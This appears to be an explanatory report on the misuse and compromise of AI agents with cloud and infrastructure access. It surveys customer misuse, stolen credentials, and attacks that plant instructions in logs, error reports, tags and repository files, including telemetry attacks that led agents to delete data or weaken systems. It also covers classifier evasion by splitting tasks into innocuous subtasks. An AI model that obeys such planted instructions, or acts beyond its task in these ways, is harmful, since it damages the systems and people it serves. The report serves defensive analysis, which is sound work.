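# Misuse of AI agents with cloud and infrastructure access, and how to prevent harmful uses nobody anticipated

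## What can an AI agent with cloud access change, and who could turn it to harm?

An infrastructure agent is an AI model that can call tools to read or change cloud systems. Software teams use these agents to find out why a website has slowed down, restart a hung service, rewrite network rules and release new code. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March 2026. AWS (2026) describes it as a teammate that "resolves and proactively prevents incidents". Microsoft sells a similar product, Azure SRE Agent, named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Companies also let general-purpose coding assistants work on the same systems.

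An AI agent that can repair a live system can also break it. Customer misuse is harmful use of an agent by someone who has, or appears to have, the right to use it. Compromise means an outsider has gained influence over the agent, its software or its credentials. Unanticipated harmful use is harm by a route that the designers of the controls never listed. It can begin with a customer, an outsider or a mistake.

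### How a cloud is run

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage, databases and networks. Customers manage them by sending requests over the internet, for example to create a database, open a network port or delete a storage bucket (a container for files). The interfaces that accept these requests make up the control plane. Scripts, AI agents and engineers using a web page all send it the same kind of request, and a one-line request can delete a database holding years of data.

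Companies usually keep more than one copy of their systems. Production is the live copy that customers depend on, and staging is a copy where engineers test changes before releasing them. The separation can be weak because the same control plane often runs both, and the request that deletes a staging database may differ by a single word from the request that deletes the production one. Permissions are the main thing keeping staging and production apart.

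A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system. Software presents a token with each request, and many tokens expire after a few hours. A role is a cloud identity that a person or program can take on temporarily. The customer writes policies that list each role's permissions. Whenever a role sends a request, the provider's identity and access management (IAM) system, such as AWS IAM, identifies the role and checks the request against the policies.

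Security engineers call a component that checks each action against a policy before it takes effect a reference monitor. It can be trusted only if no request can bypass it and nobody under its control can change it. The closest equivalent in a cloud is IAM. It runs outside the agent, so nothing the agent reads can change its rules unless the agent's role lets it edit policies. A policy can be an allowlist, which permits only the actions it names, or a denylist, which permits everything except the actions it names.

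The principle of least privilege is to give a person or program only the permissions its task needs. The blast radius is the most damage one identity or component can cause if it goes wrong. AWS advises customers to start from the blast radius when they write an agent's permissions: "You must assume an agent can do anything within its granted entitlements". This is because a reviewer can find every request an ordinary program will send by reading its source code, while an agent's code shows only which tools exist, and the model chooses among them as it runs.

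Ambient authority is permission that a tool inherits from where it runs. For example, a developer's laptop may hold cloud keys in environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to the programs it starts. Any command an agent runs there can use those keys, even though nobody decided that the agent's task needed them.

Language models receive their instructions and the data they work on as one stream of text, so a stranger who writes some of the data can slip an instruction into it. This attack is called prompt injection. When it succeeds against an agent with cloud permissions, the agent becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, places confused-deputy attacks at the stage where a model gains tools. At that stage, a model's factual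 errors, which used to produce only bad text, can also lead to irreversible actions.

### Three ways an agent gets access

A coding agent such as Claude Code or Kiro can run on a developer's own machine and use whatever credentials the developer keeps there. It can reach the cloud either through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools to a model in a standard format, or by typing commands into a shell as the developer would. According to AWS, developers often let the agent use a personal administrator role, a shared development role or even a production role. Those roles carry broad permissions because companies counted on a human to think before deleting anything, but an agent can make thousands of requests in seconds. The requests also carry the developer's identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South et al., 2025) warns that agents often act indistinguishably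 from users and that this leaves gaps in accountability.

A hosted operations agent runs on the cloud provider's machines under its own role. AWS's agent reads logs, performance figures, code and deployment records to find the cause of a failure. At first, the only changes it could make were opening tickets and support cases, according to an AWS security guide from that period. On 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new* (2026), customers gained the option of "directed actions", which create or modify resources. The option is off by default. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026) describes a test that week on a demonstration network with a broken route. After Takayama clicked Approve, the agent added the missing route and the application recovered.

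AWS has since renamed the product AWS Ops Agent. AWS advertises that the agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and that nothing runs until an operator approves. AWS's *Document history* (2026) gives 2 December as the date of the instructions for running a repair plan one stage at a time.

Azure SRE Agent has a wider reach. It works through Azure's command-line tool, `az`, and Microsoft says, "If you can run it in `az`, your agent can run it too." The exceptions include deletions and commands that touch Azure's store of secrets. A new agent can only read, and the customer decides which permissions to add and whether each change needs approval. In Microsoft's example, a memory alarm goes off at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds memory use at 94% with no recent release to explain it, retrieves a note that a restart fixed the same fault before, restarts the service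 and confirms that memory use has dropped to 42%. The available commands also include resizing machines and creating role assignments, which give an identity new permissions, so the agent may be able to give others the power to make changes.

An agent can also work inside a continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline, the series of automated steps that builds new code, tests it and releases it to production. In one arrangement that AWS describes, a repair plan from DevOps Agent becomes the prompt for Kiro, which runs unattended with advance permission to read, write, search and use a shell. Kiro edits the application code or the template that defines the infrastructure, then opens a pull request, a proposed change for a colleague to review. Kiro's edits reach production only through the pipeline, which applies whatever a developer approves and merges.

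Coding agents read a lot of text that strangers can write, such as web pages and bug reports. AWS guidance from August 2026 ranks prompt injection through such content as the most severe of the risks it lists.

### Who could turn it to harm

Six kinds of actor could cause harm through an infrastructure agent. One is someone who attacks the software supply chain, which is the outside code, tools and updates that a program relies on.

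| Actor | What they control | What they want | Safeguard that meets them first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised user, such as an employee with a login | Orders to the agent; often some of the data it reads | Data or changes beyond their own job; sometimes revenge | The user's own permissions, if the agent carries them along |
| Paying customer who owns the account | The agent's role, policies and settings | To turn the agent, or the rented machines, on other people | The provider's terms of use, the model's refusals and misuse monitoring |
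| Thief of an account | Somebody else's login or token | Data, money, free computing or sabotage | Login checks and short-lived credentials |
| Outsider who writes data the agent reads | Text in a ticket, log, web page or code repository | An action they have no permission to take | Limits on what the agent reads; filters for injected instructions |
| Attacker on the software supply chain | A tool, library or update that the agent loads | Credentials, or access to many companies at once | Vetting of tools and updates before installation |
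| The agent itself, without malicious direction | Every tool and permission within its reach | No harmful aim; the model has misread the task or reasoned badly about it | The permissions of its role |

Authorised users often pose a risk because the agent has more access than they do. In an AWS demonstration, one agent serves both Sales and Finance staff. Each request includes the employee's department, and the database blocks access to the other department's records. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) reports that this restriction is enforced outside the agent, so it holds even after a successful prompt injection. AWS's technical walkthrough also includes a token that binds the user's identity to the agent's. These controls don't restrain a customer who owns the account, because that customer sets the permissions.

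One person can also fit two rows of the table. The security guide for AWS's hosted agent warns about authorised users who can edit logs or resource tags (labels that customers put on cloud resources), both of which the agent reads. An employee could therefore plant an instruction there instead of giving it openly, and would gain by doing so wherever the agent's role permits actions that the employee's own role does not.

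A supply-chain attacker can misuse an agent without sending its model any text. In a scenario from AWS, an agent connects to an MCP server that contains a library someone has altered. The server's tool then uses the agent's legitimate permissions to copy sensitive files to the attacker. AWS also describes a loss that involves no attacker, in which an agent analysing storage costs wrongly concludes that production data in active use is unused and deletes it to save money.

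### What happened when a researcher tried it

Those scenarios are hypothetical, but Goel (2026), who works at Microsoft, ran some similar ones on a working agent in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*. Goel describes an agent as four components, A = (M, T, E, P): the language model M, its tools T, the environment E where the tools run, and the authority P available to the agent. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum the task requires and passes into the tools, which can happen even when nothing is broken. Goel assumes a benign but fallible agent, cloud services that work as designed, and attackers who can influence what the agent reads but cannot alter its code, which leaves out much of what a supply-chain attacker does.

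Goel sorts the risks into six overlapping classes:

- Capability–intent mismatch: someone has granted the agent more powerful tools than its job requires. A code-review agent with a shell can read sensitive files or edit files outside the review.
- Ambient authority leakage: the environment supplies privileges that nobody granted for the task. An agent in a container that holds AWS credentials can open storage buckets while it processes a stranger's code.
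- Indirect secret exposure: a key or password escapes through a log or an error message, even though the agent never prints it in an answer.
- State persistence and propagation: a change to a file, database or configuration outlasts the agent's session and affects later work, including production releases.
- Prompt injection and instruction override: text in a repository replaces the agent's instructions and leads straight to a tool call.
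- Composition and chaining: each step is harmless alone and the sequence is not.

Three scenarios show how these combine. In the first, a coding agent needs a shell to run tests, and its container holds credentials and can reach internal services. An attacker can steal the credentials without exploiting a software flaw, by planting instructions in the project's documentation. The agent follows the instructions as part of its analysis and sends the credentials out in a network request.

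Isolating the agent is not enough, as the pipeline scenario shows. An agent may run in a sandbox, a closed environment with few permissions, and still start a workflow that runs elsewhere with production credentials, which Goel calls privilege amplification. By chaining such workflows, the agent may also bypass an approval step that would normally guard a release.

Goel's third case is a company-wide assistant that works under enterprise credentials. An employee without access to a repository can ask the assistant to fetch its contents, and an attacker who takes over that employee's account gets the same access.

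For the experiment, Goel built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with tools to read files, write files, run shell commands, make web requests and start a pipeline. The agent did each of four tasks ten times without protection and ten times with a defence chosen for that task, 80 runs in all. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond the intended scope, for instance by using a privileged tool unnecessarily, reading a secret or sending data out.

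| Risk | Defence | Unsafe runs out of 10, before and after | Completed tasks out of 10, before and after | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a shell where file tools suffice | Tool allowlist | 4, then 0 | 7, then 6 | +36 seconds |
| Injected instructions in repository files | Content filter | 9, then 5 | 10, then 10 | +3,219 seconds |
| Secrets in environment variables | Cleaning the environment | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 | +23 seconds |
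| Pipeline script that sends secrets out | Policy check | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 | −208 seconds |

Two of the zeros were almost guaranteed, because an agent cannot misuse a shell it doesn't have or leak a secret that is no longer in its environment, however badly the model reasons. Filtering content was harder because the filter had to distinguish hostile text from legitimate text about the same task. With the filter, half the runs still went wrong, and the agent lost most of an hour to retries around the filtered material. The policy check worked on the one kind of leak that Goel had set up.

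With only ten runs per condition, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four, and the fall from nine to five could be luck. If the filter did nothing, a gap at least that large would still appear about 14% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. "Unsafe" covers a wide range, from an unnecessary shell command to the theft of credentials. Goel presents the work as an illustration on one model and four artificial tasks, and does not estimate how common these failures are in real companies. Every defence targeted a danger Goel had already named, so the experiment offers no evidence about unanticipated dangers.

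It supports the narrower claim that an agent can cause serious harm using only permissions it legitimately holds, which is a problem for any safeguard that works by checking permissions.

### One request with four histories

Suppose a retailer's engineers use a coding agent under a role that may delete databases, since they retire old ones every month. One afternoon the control plane receives a request to delete a database called `orders-archive`. The credential is valid and the role has the permission. At least four different events could lie behind the request:

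- An engineer told the agent to delete the database, perhaps to save money and perhaps out of spite.
- The agent was reading a support ticket in which an outsider had hidden an instruction to delete it.
- A thief copied the role's token and sent the request directly, without using the agent.
- The engineer asked the agent to clear out unused databases, and the model wrongly included this one.

The permission check computes something like

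decision = f(role, action, resource, conditions)

where the conditions can cover matters such as the region, the resource's tags, the time of day and the network the request came from. In all four histories the role is the engineers' role, the action is deletion and the resource is `orders-archive`. If the thief is working from inside the company's network, the conditions match too. A function with identical inputs returns identical outputs, so the check permits all four requests or refuses all four. Refusing them would also stop the engineers from retiring old databases. The reason for the request, which is the only thing that differs, is not among the inputs.

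The provider can add inputs, and some of them help. A condition on the source network would catch a thief who connects from elsewhere but miss one who has taken over the developer's laptop.

The MCP servers that AWS runs label every request that passes through them, and a customer can write a policy that forbids deletion whenever the label is present. AWS acknowledges that without some such label, its policies cannot distinguish an agent's action from a human's. In the retailer's case, the policy would block a deletion the agent sent through these servers, whether it resulted from the engineer's order, the injection or the mistake. It would not block the thief's request, which would have no label and be treated as a human's. Nor would it block the agent if it ran the deletion from a shell, because that request would also be unlabelled.

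At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS announced a more general remedy, IAM for Agents. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026), it gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* contrasts this with agents that work under a human employee's permissions. Separate identities would make the logs far more useful and let a company give the agent fewer permissions than its engineers have. AWS guidance goes further and distinguishes between the agent, the role it runs under, the individual call and the user behind it. These measures establish who is acting, but they don't show whether the agent has been manipulated, because an agent that has read a ticket containing malicious instructions still has the same identity and works for the same user.

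Limiting the agent to the user's permissions, as in the Sales and Finance demonstration, blocks injected instructions to do things the user isn't allowed to do. But the engineer here is allowed to delete databases, so this limit wouldn't block an injected instruction to delete one.

The hosted products avoid this example by refusing deletions. Azure SRE Agent blocks delete commands, and Takayama, citing AWS's documentation, reports that AWS's agent declines to delete resources even after an operator approves. But the same argument applies to any change these agents are allowed to make. The control plane receives the same restart request whether an engineer ordered it or a forged log entry prompted it.

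An investigator may be able to tell the four histories apart from the conversation with the engineer, the text of the ticket, the theft of the token and the model's reasoning. A permission check takes none of this into account. AWS's hosted agent, for example, keeps a journal of its reasoning steps and actions that it cannot edit afterwards. A similar record at the retailer could help an investigator tell the injection from the mistake, but it would contain nothing about a thief who never used the agent.

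## How do customers misuse agents they are entitled to use?

A person with a valid login has already passed the main barrier between an agent and the systems it can change. That person may be an employee who wants to do more than the job allows, a paying customer who wants to attack somebody else, or a thief using an honest customer's login. An employer can restrain its staff by limiting what the agent does for them. The companies that sell the model and the cloud service are responsible for stopping a customer who plans an attack. Thieves are the hardest for these companies to stop, because they use the name and payment card of a customer who has already been approved.

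### Employees who use the agent to reach further

Authorised users may sometimes be able to misuse AWS's hosted agent just by asking it a question, without the instructions planted in the data it reads that AWS warned about. The agent reads the customer's cloud under one role, and staff read its findings under another. An employee with no right to open the payroll system's logs could therefore still ask the agent why payroll is running slowly. The answer may contain names or salaries from those logs, because the agent doesn't filter personal information out of its summaries and chat replies. AWS advises customers to remove personal information before it reaches the logs.

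AWS leaves most of the prevention to the customer, who decides who may use the agent, who may write to the data it reads and how much its role permits. AWS does log each request to the agent through its CloudTrail service, including the sender, time and IP address. These logs may deter an employee who hopes to keep the job, but they do less to deter one who has already decided to leave.

Researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs found a more serious version of the problem in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform on which AWS customers run their own agents. According to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*, a single prompt could make an agent reveal its temporary credentials. The default role was too broad, so those credentials also gave access to other agents in the same account and region, including their source code and stored conversations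 with users. Anyone allowed to chat with a minor agent might therefore have reached the company's most important one. Zenity told AWS in December 2025. AWS stopped prompts from extracting the credentials by February 2026 but did not deal with the excessive permissions until September.

Google Cloud (2026) reports that malicious insiders increasingly use their employers' cloud systems to take data. The finding covers insiders in general, and there is little public evidence of employees using infrastructure agents to do this. Employers have little reason to publicise such cases, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that they are rare.

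### Customers who turn an agent on other people

There is far more evidence about customers who attack strangers, because AI companies investigate them and publish the results. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to extort government, health care, emergency services and religious organisations. The agent scouted networks, collected credentials and helped break in. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month.

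Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and left agents searching for software flaws while its members were away.

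Anthropic picked those cases because they were unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a wider view, based on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had misused Claude Code. The researchers scored each account's risk out of 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

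The study acknowledges that better detection may explain part of that rise. The sample also leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch. Most people in the sample wanted help with preparation. Of the 832, 560 used the model to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Manipulating cloud infrastructure was comparatively rare. The study is therefore better evidence about attackers who use an agent to write code than about those who use one to control cloud infrastructure.

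The users' technical skill was a poor predictor of the danger they posed. It correlated with the rest of the risk score at only 0.28, accounting for about 8% of the variation. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes an unskilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to access more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got into the devices without exploiting any flaw in them, because their owners had left management ports open to the internet with weak passwords.

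### Thieves who pose as the customer

An API key is a credential that a program presents when it calls a service such as an AI model. Whoever holds the key can use the service at the owner's expense. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes losing one.

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a dashboard written largely by AI. A flaw in the dashboard silently disabled its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access, which the model's developer had given METR for free. The key worked only on public models. METR protects credentials for unreleased models, and for models without the usual safeguards, more strictly, and found no sign that the attacker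 had reached them.

Smaller customers lack that protection. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a team of three developers in Mexico whose bill rose to about 455 times its usual monthly amount after someone used their stolen key over two days in February 2026.

Thieves test stolen credentials almost immediately. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (2026), the security researcher hrbrmstr describes placing decoy AWS credentials on a network of fake servers. Over six days, six machines in Google's cloud took 53 of them and tried each one within ten seconds on the cheapest model in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for calling AI models.

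According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen AI credential, use it to get computing power at someone else's expense, or use it to hide their identity, because the activity appears under the owner's name. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys.

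Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 8 September 2026, describes an attacker who used stolen cloud access in a similar way. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud, then used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to assemble a team of agents there. The agents scanned other organisations for weaknesses, collected credentials, fixed their own technical faults and changed internet addresses without an operator. The campaign took less than six hours and compromised thousands of credentials. Its traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked like a legitimate customer's. CyberInsider notes that the techniques were familiar and only the speed and independence were new. Google had still seen no fully autonomous attack,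 from discovery to exploitation, against a real target.

Two campaigns that autumn relied on stolen access to keep running. The first used Artex, an open-source agent for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems and find weaknesses. AWS says that from 3 October to 5 November 2026, Artex agents mistook its decoy servers for services that give access to AI models and sent them requests containing the agents' working memory. This memory described how the agents searched for exposed AI applications, extracted keys from them, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used the pooled keys to make the model calls that found more keys.

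The records named hundreds of targets, though Amazon cautioned that the attackers did not necessarily breach every one, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Amazon attributed the activity with moderate confidence to several groups connected to China, citing the language of the prompts, time-zone settings and instructions to avoid targets in mainland China.

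An FBI alert of 13 November describes other uses of Artex since at least August. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people in an attack on South Korean financial institutions. According to Cybernews, the alert summarises 11 earlier reports, so it should not count as separate evidence for the incidents in them.

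The other campaign, React2Keys, ran from 9 to 19 November 2026. CloudSEK, the security firm that named it, recovered the thieves' log of stolen data. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* gives counts by type that add up to 54,118 credentials, including 7,777 for cloud services and 2,989 for AI services. The thieves watched public records of new website certificates to find new applications, and used the victims' AI subscriptions and cloud accounts to find more. Mint's *Hackers steal over 50,000 AI, cloud, access keys in 10 days* (2026) reports that the figure of about 19,000 servers comes from the thieves' own list, which may not be accurate.

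A stolen cloud credential can do more damage than a stolen AI key because it may expose the owner's data as well as let the thief spend the owner's money. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes attackers who used valid AWS credentials and a modified copy of Artex to map victims' accounts, databases and storage. Amazon replied that its services had "operated as designed". That is true, but services working as designed still accept valid credentials when an attacker uses them.

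### What each provider control assumes

AI providers use five main controls against misuse by customers. Each depends on an assumption that a determined customer or a thief can try to break.

| Control | What it assumes | Against harmless-looking subtasks | Against a stolen account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check at sign-up | The person who passed the check is the one sending requests | No direct effect | Fails, because the thief inherits the approval |
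| Stronger models for vetted customers only | Serious harm needs the stronger model | Limits how good the help can be | Holds until a thief robs a vetted customer |
| Classifier on requests | The harm shows in the text | Weak if each request looks ordinary | Can work, unless the thief spreads the work over many accounts |
| Spending and rate limits | Misuse uses more than normal work, and someone has set the limit | Weak if the work is cheap | Caps the loss on each key |
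| Account ban | A replacement costs more than it is worth | Works only after detection | Cuts off the thief and the owner together |

**Identity checks**, whether voluntary or required by law, give a provider someone to hold responsible. Criminals already attack such checks elsewhere. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that automated sign-ups at currency exchanges and marketplaces, including the identity checks. The group also had people complete genuine identity checks through imitation websites while it captured the approved sessions. Better document checks would not have stopped this, because the documents and the people were both real.

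**Tiered access** reserves the most capable models, or versions with fewer safeguards, for customers the provider has vetted. In the operations it disrupted up to August 2026, Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on the more restricted Fable and Mythos. The restrictions and safeguards may have worked, or misuse of Fable and Mythos may have gone undetected. The less restricted models were also good enough for everything the espionage groups and extortionists did.

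The tiers also give attackers a reason to target vetted customers. The group that attacked identity checks turned to the AI industry, where it tricked one vendor's automated test environment into exposing the keys stored in it. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. In May 2026, hackers who may also have wanted access to frontier models mounted a sustained attack on METR. A bug had left some sensitive model outputs reachable from the internet at the time, but METR found no indication that the attackers discovered it.

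**Classifiers** are models that label requests as harmful or acceptable. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic uses them on its most capable models to block incoming requests for prohibited work such as ransomware development and mass data theft. An attacker can avoid making such requests by splitting the job into ordinary programming tasks.

Misuse can involve ordinary coding tasks, as it did in a credential-theft operation called Bissa scanner. The DFIR Report, a security research group, found the operation's server exposed on the internet, with signs that Claude Code had helped troubleshoot and refine the collection system. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* (2026) reports that the operation succeeded more than 900 times. One of the investigators told iTnews that the operator's own software did the scanning and exploitation, while Claude helped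 the operator understand and fix the code. The researchers couldn't see the operator's prompts, so they don't know whether the operator deceived the model or never said what the code was for.

Legitimate security work can look just as suspicious as misuse. Cisco Talos collected prompt logs that attackers left behind and found that many of the attackers were using AI for vulnerability research or bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to people who report flaws. A classifier that blocked all such requests would mostly block people whom companies have asked to test their systems.

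Anthropic's answer is to look at sequences of actions as well as single requests. The espionage campaign it made public in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 in the study by Guru and colleagues, yet it used 30 attack techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. It stood out because Claude Code carried out long sequences of steps by itself, while humans set the direction and controlled the final download of data. A provider needs to see most of a sequence to detect it. The French-speaking hacktivist rotated stolen keys so that the traffic blended with the owners' own, and the attacker on the FortiGate devices used more than one AI company. The records of any one account or provider might then show only a few unremarkable steps.

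**Spending and rate limits** did not catch the theft from METR, although it was large enough that they should have. METR was not paying for the model access, so there was no bill to grow, and the provider offered no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key. Staff were used to running huge evaluations and seeing spurious rate-limit errors, and the internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding the limit. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can.

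Even a well-set spending limit applies to only one key, and thieves pool many keys. If one in ten of the AI credentials in the React2Keys log worked and each had a limit of $100 a day, the thieves could have spent nearly $30,000 a day without exceeding any owner's limit. They sorted AI keys by remaining credit and kept those with none in case the owners added more.

**Bans** make an attacker start again, which costs money. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026. Bans may have contributed, but Google also saw more buyers, which would also raise the price. Banning a stolen account also stops the victim's own software. Okta, which sells login systems, says some AI providers respond more mildly by logging the user out and removing the payment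 card. This limits the loss and lets the owner sign back in.

None of the five controls works against an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, once an attacker runs it privately, because the provider never sees the requests and has no account to close. Google suspects that one China-linked group installed such a model inside its victims' clouds. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* points out that detection then depends more on the victim's own cloud security. A sudden order for expensive graphics processors would be one sign of this. In April 2026, another attacker used an exposed access token to rent such machines at a victim's expense.

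Withdrawing software after release doesn't solve this either. Artex's developer took down the original code on 8 October, but researchers still counted more than 1,600 exposed Artex control panels in early November. Artex has no model of its own, and the FBI found that attackers using it favoured the DeepSeek Flash family, which was capable, cheap and showed no observable guardrails when users described their attacks as penetration testing. Tiered access still helps somewhat, because people who are denied the strongest hosted models have to use what they can download.

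### When the blocks stop the defenders

In July 2026 these controls hindered investigators at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators were studying an intrusion into their own systems by agents that turned out to be OpenAI's (METR, 2026). The intruder's log held more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and they wanted AI to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

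The team first tried leading models through commercial services. The analysis meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code in bulk, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

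Like the permission check in the retailer's example, a classifier given only the text cannot distinguish a defender's pasted attack log from the attacker's own. Tracing a break-in requires similar knowledge to committing one, which people in security call dual use.

Providers still have a good case for blocking. In one intrusion that Anthropic investigated, the attacker went from a stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud in about three hours, so a ban after a day's review would have come too late. Anyone can also claim to be a defender, and the popularity of DeepSeek among Artex's attackers suggests that attackers favor models that accept the claim. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

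But refusals can be harmful as well as inconvenient, and attackers have begun to exploit them. SiliconANGLE reports that Google found malware containing extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. The requests were probably meant to make AI security scanners refuse to read the file, leaving its malicious code unexamined.

Vetted access is the main remedy available. Anthropic sends higher-risk dual-use work through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved defenders continue with tasks that safeguards would otherwise stop. Anthropic then also considers the customer's identity and occupation, which it would otherwise have to infer from attack commands.

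Defenders need to be approved for vetted access before an emergency, since they may not be able to get approval during one. The intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, for example, when applying would have been difficult. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines. That seems sensible even for those with vetted access, because the logs can be very sensitive.

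A vetted account is also more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one. The US standards agency NIST has warned that fixed API keys don't prove who is using them, according to Biometric Update. It recommends giving agents credentials that are issued as needed, work only for the intended recipient and expire when the need ends. With such credentials, a key copied from an approved defender would soon be useless elsewhere, but a thief who controlled the defender's laptop could continue to act as the defender.

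## How can an outsider take control of the agent?

An outsider may not need a login to take control of an infrastructure agent. The agent reads text written by strangers, runs on third-party software, opens project files and, in hosted products, accepts connections over the internet. Attackers or researchers have exploited each of these. Only some of the attacks use prompt injection, which hides instructions in data, so an attacker could still take control of an agent whose model resisted prompt injection perfectly.

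### Through the data it reads

Operations agents work mainly from telemetry, the records of a running system's behaviour. Logs list events such as errors, metrics track quantities such as memory use, and traces follow a request through the programs that handle it. Outsiders can't edit these records, but they supply some of the words in them. When somebody tries to log in under a name that doesn't exist, a well-designed application records the name because an engineer may need it to diagnose the problem. If the visitor typed a sentence instead of a name, the application would record that too. Logs also pick up the addresses of missing pages that visitors request and the text a browser sends to identify itself. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a cloud provider should record such text faithfully, but that doing so passes an attacker's words to everyone who uses the log.

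An attack that a firewall blocks can still reach an agent through the logs. *The firewall blocked the attack* (Churchill, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm Tenet in August 2026. The researchers sent a web request containing a hidden instruction. A company's firewall blocked the request and logged it. An agent that later read the log followed the instruction and changed the company's DNS records, which direct web visitors and email to the right machines. One leading coding agent followed the instruction in nine of ten attempts. Tenet counted 48 organisations with the same exposed setup.

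Error reports can carry instructions too. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes another Tenet demonstration, in which the researchers sent a fake report to Sentry, a service that collects software errors. They needed only a credential that websites publish so that visitors' browsers can report faults. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the error, the agent ran the researchers' code with the developer's privileges. Telling the agent to ignore such material did not prevent this.

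Resource tags are harder to tamper with, because changing one takes a cloud permission. The cloud security vendor Orca Security imagined an attacker who breaks into a minor cost-tracking program whose role can do little except edit the tags on rented machines. Orca's researchers then planted instructions in a tag in their own demonstration account. Prowler, an open-source security scanner, collected the tag, and the researchers used it to steer Prowler's AI assistant. The demonstration did no damage, but it supported AWS's warning about people who can edit tags. Companies should therefore assume that anyone who can edit tags can send instructions to any agent that reads them.

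#### A false diagnosis

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of attacks through telemetry. AIOps means AI for IT operations. The test assumes an attacker who has no login and knows only what the target makes public. The attacker provokes errors, which put the attacker's words into the telemetry. Enough errors also set off an alert, which starts the agent.

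The planted text in the log offers a false cause for the errors and a "fix" that would weaken the system, such as going back to an old version of a program with a known security hole. Because the agent is already looking for a cause and a fix, the text doesn't have to tell it to abandon its task. This approach worked far better than ordinary prompt injection. The researchers tried ten standard injections, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions, on their easiest target, and every attempt failed. In just over half of those runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious.

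Pasquini and colleagues ran the tailored attack 180 times, five times for each combination of three demonstration applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful fixes. The average success rate was 90%.

| What varied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
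| Harmful fix | Return to a vulnerable version 93%, add a malicious software source 88%, weaken a setting 88% |

The hotel application was the hardest to attack because the outsider's text could enter its telemetry only as part of a web address, and the address's encoding often garbled the text. The attack also worked without an alert. When the agent inspected the system on a schedule, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs against the more resistant model and agent design.

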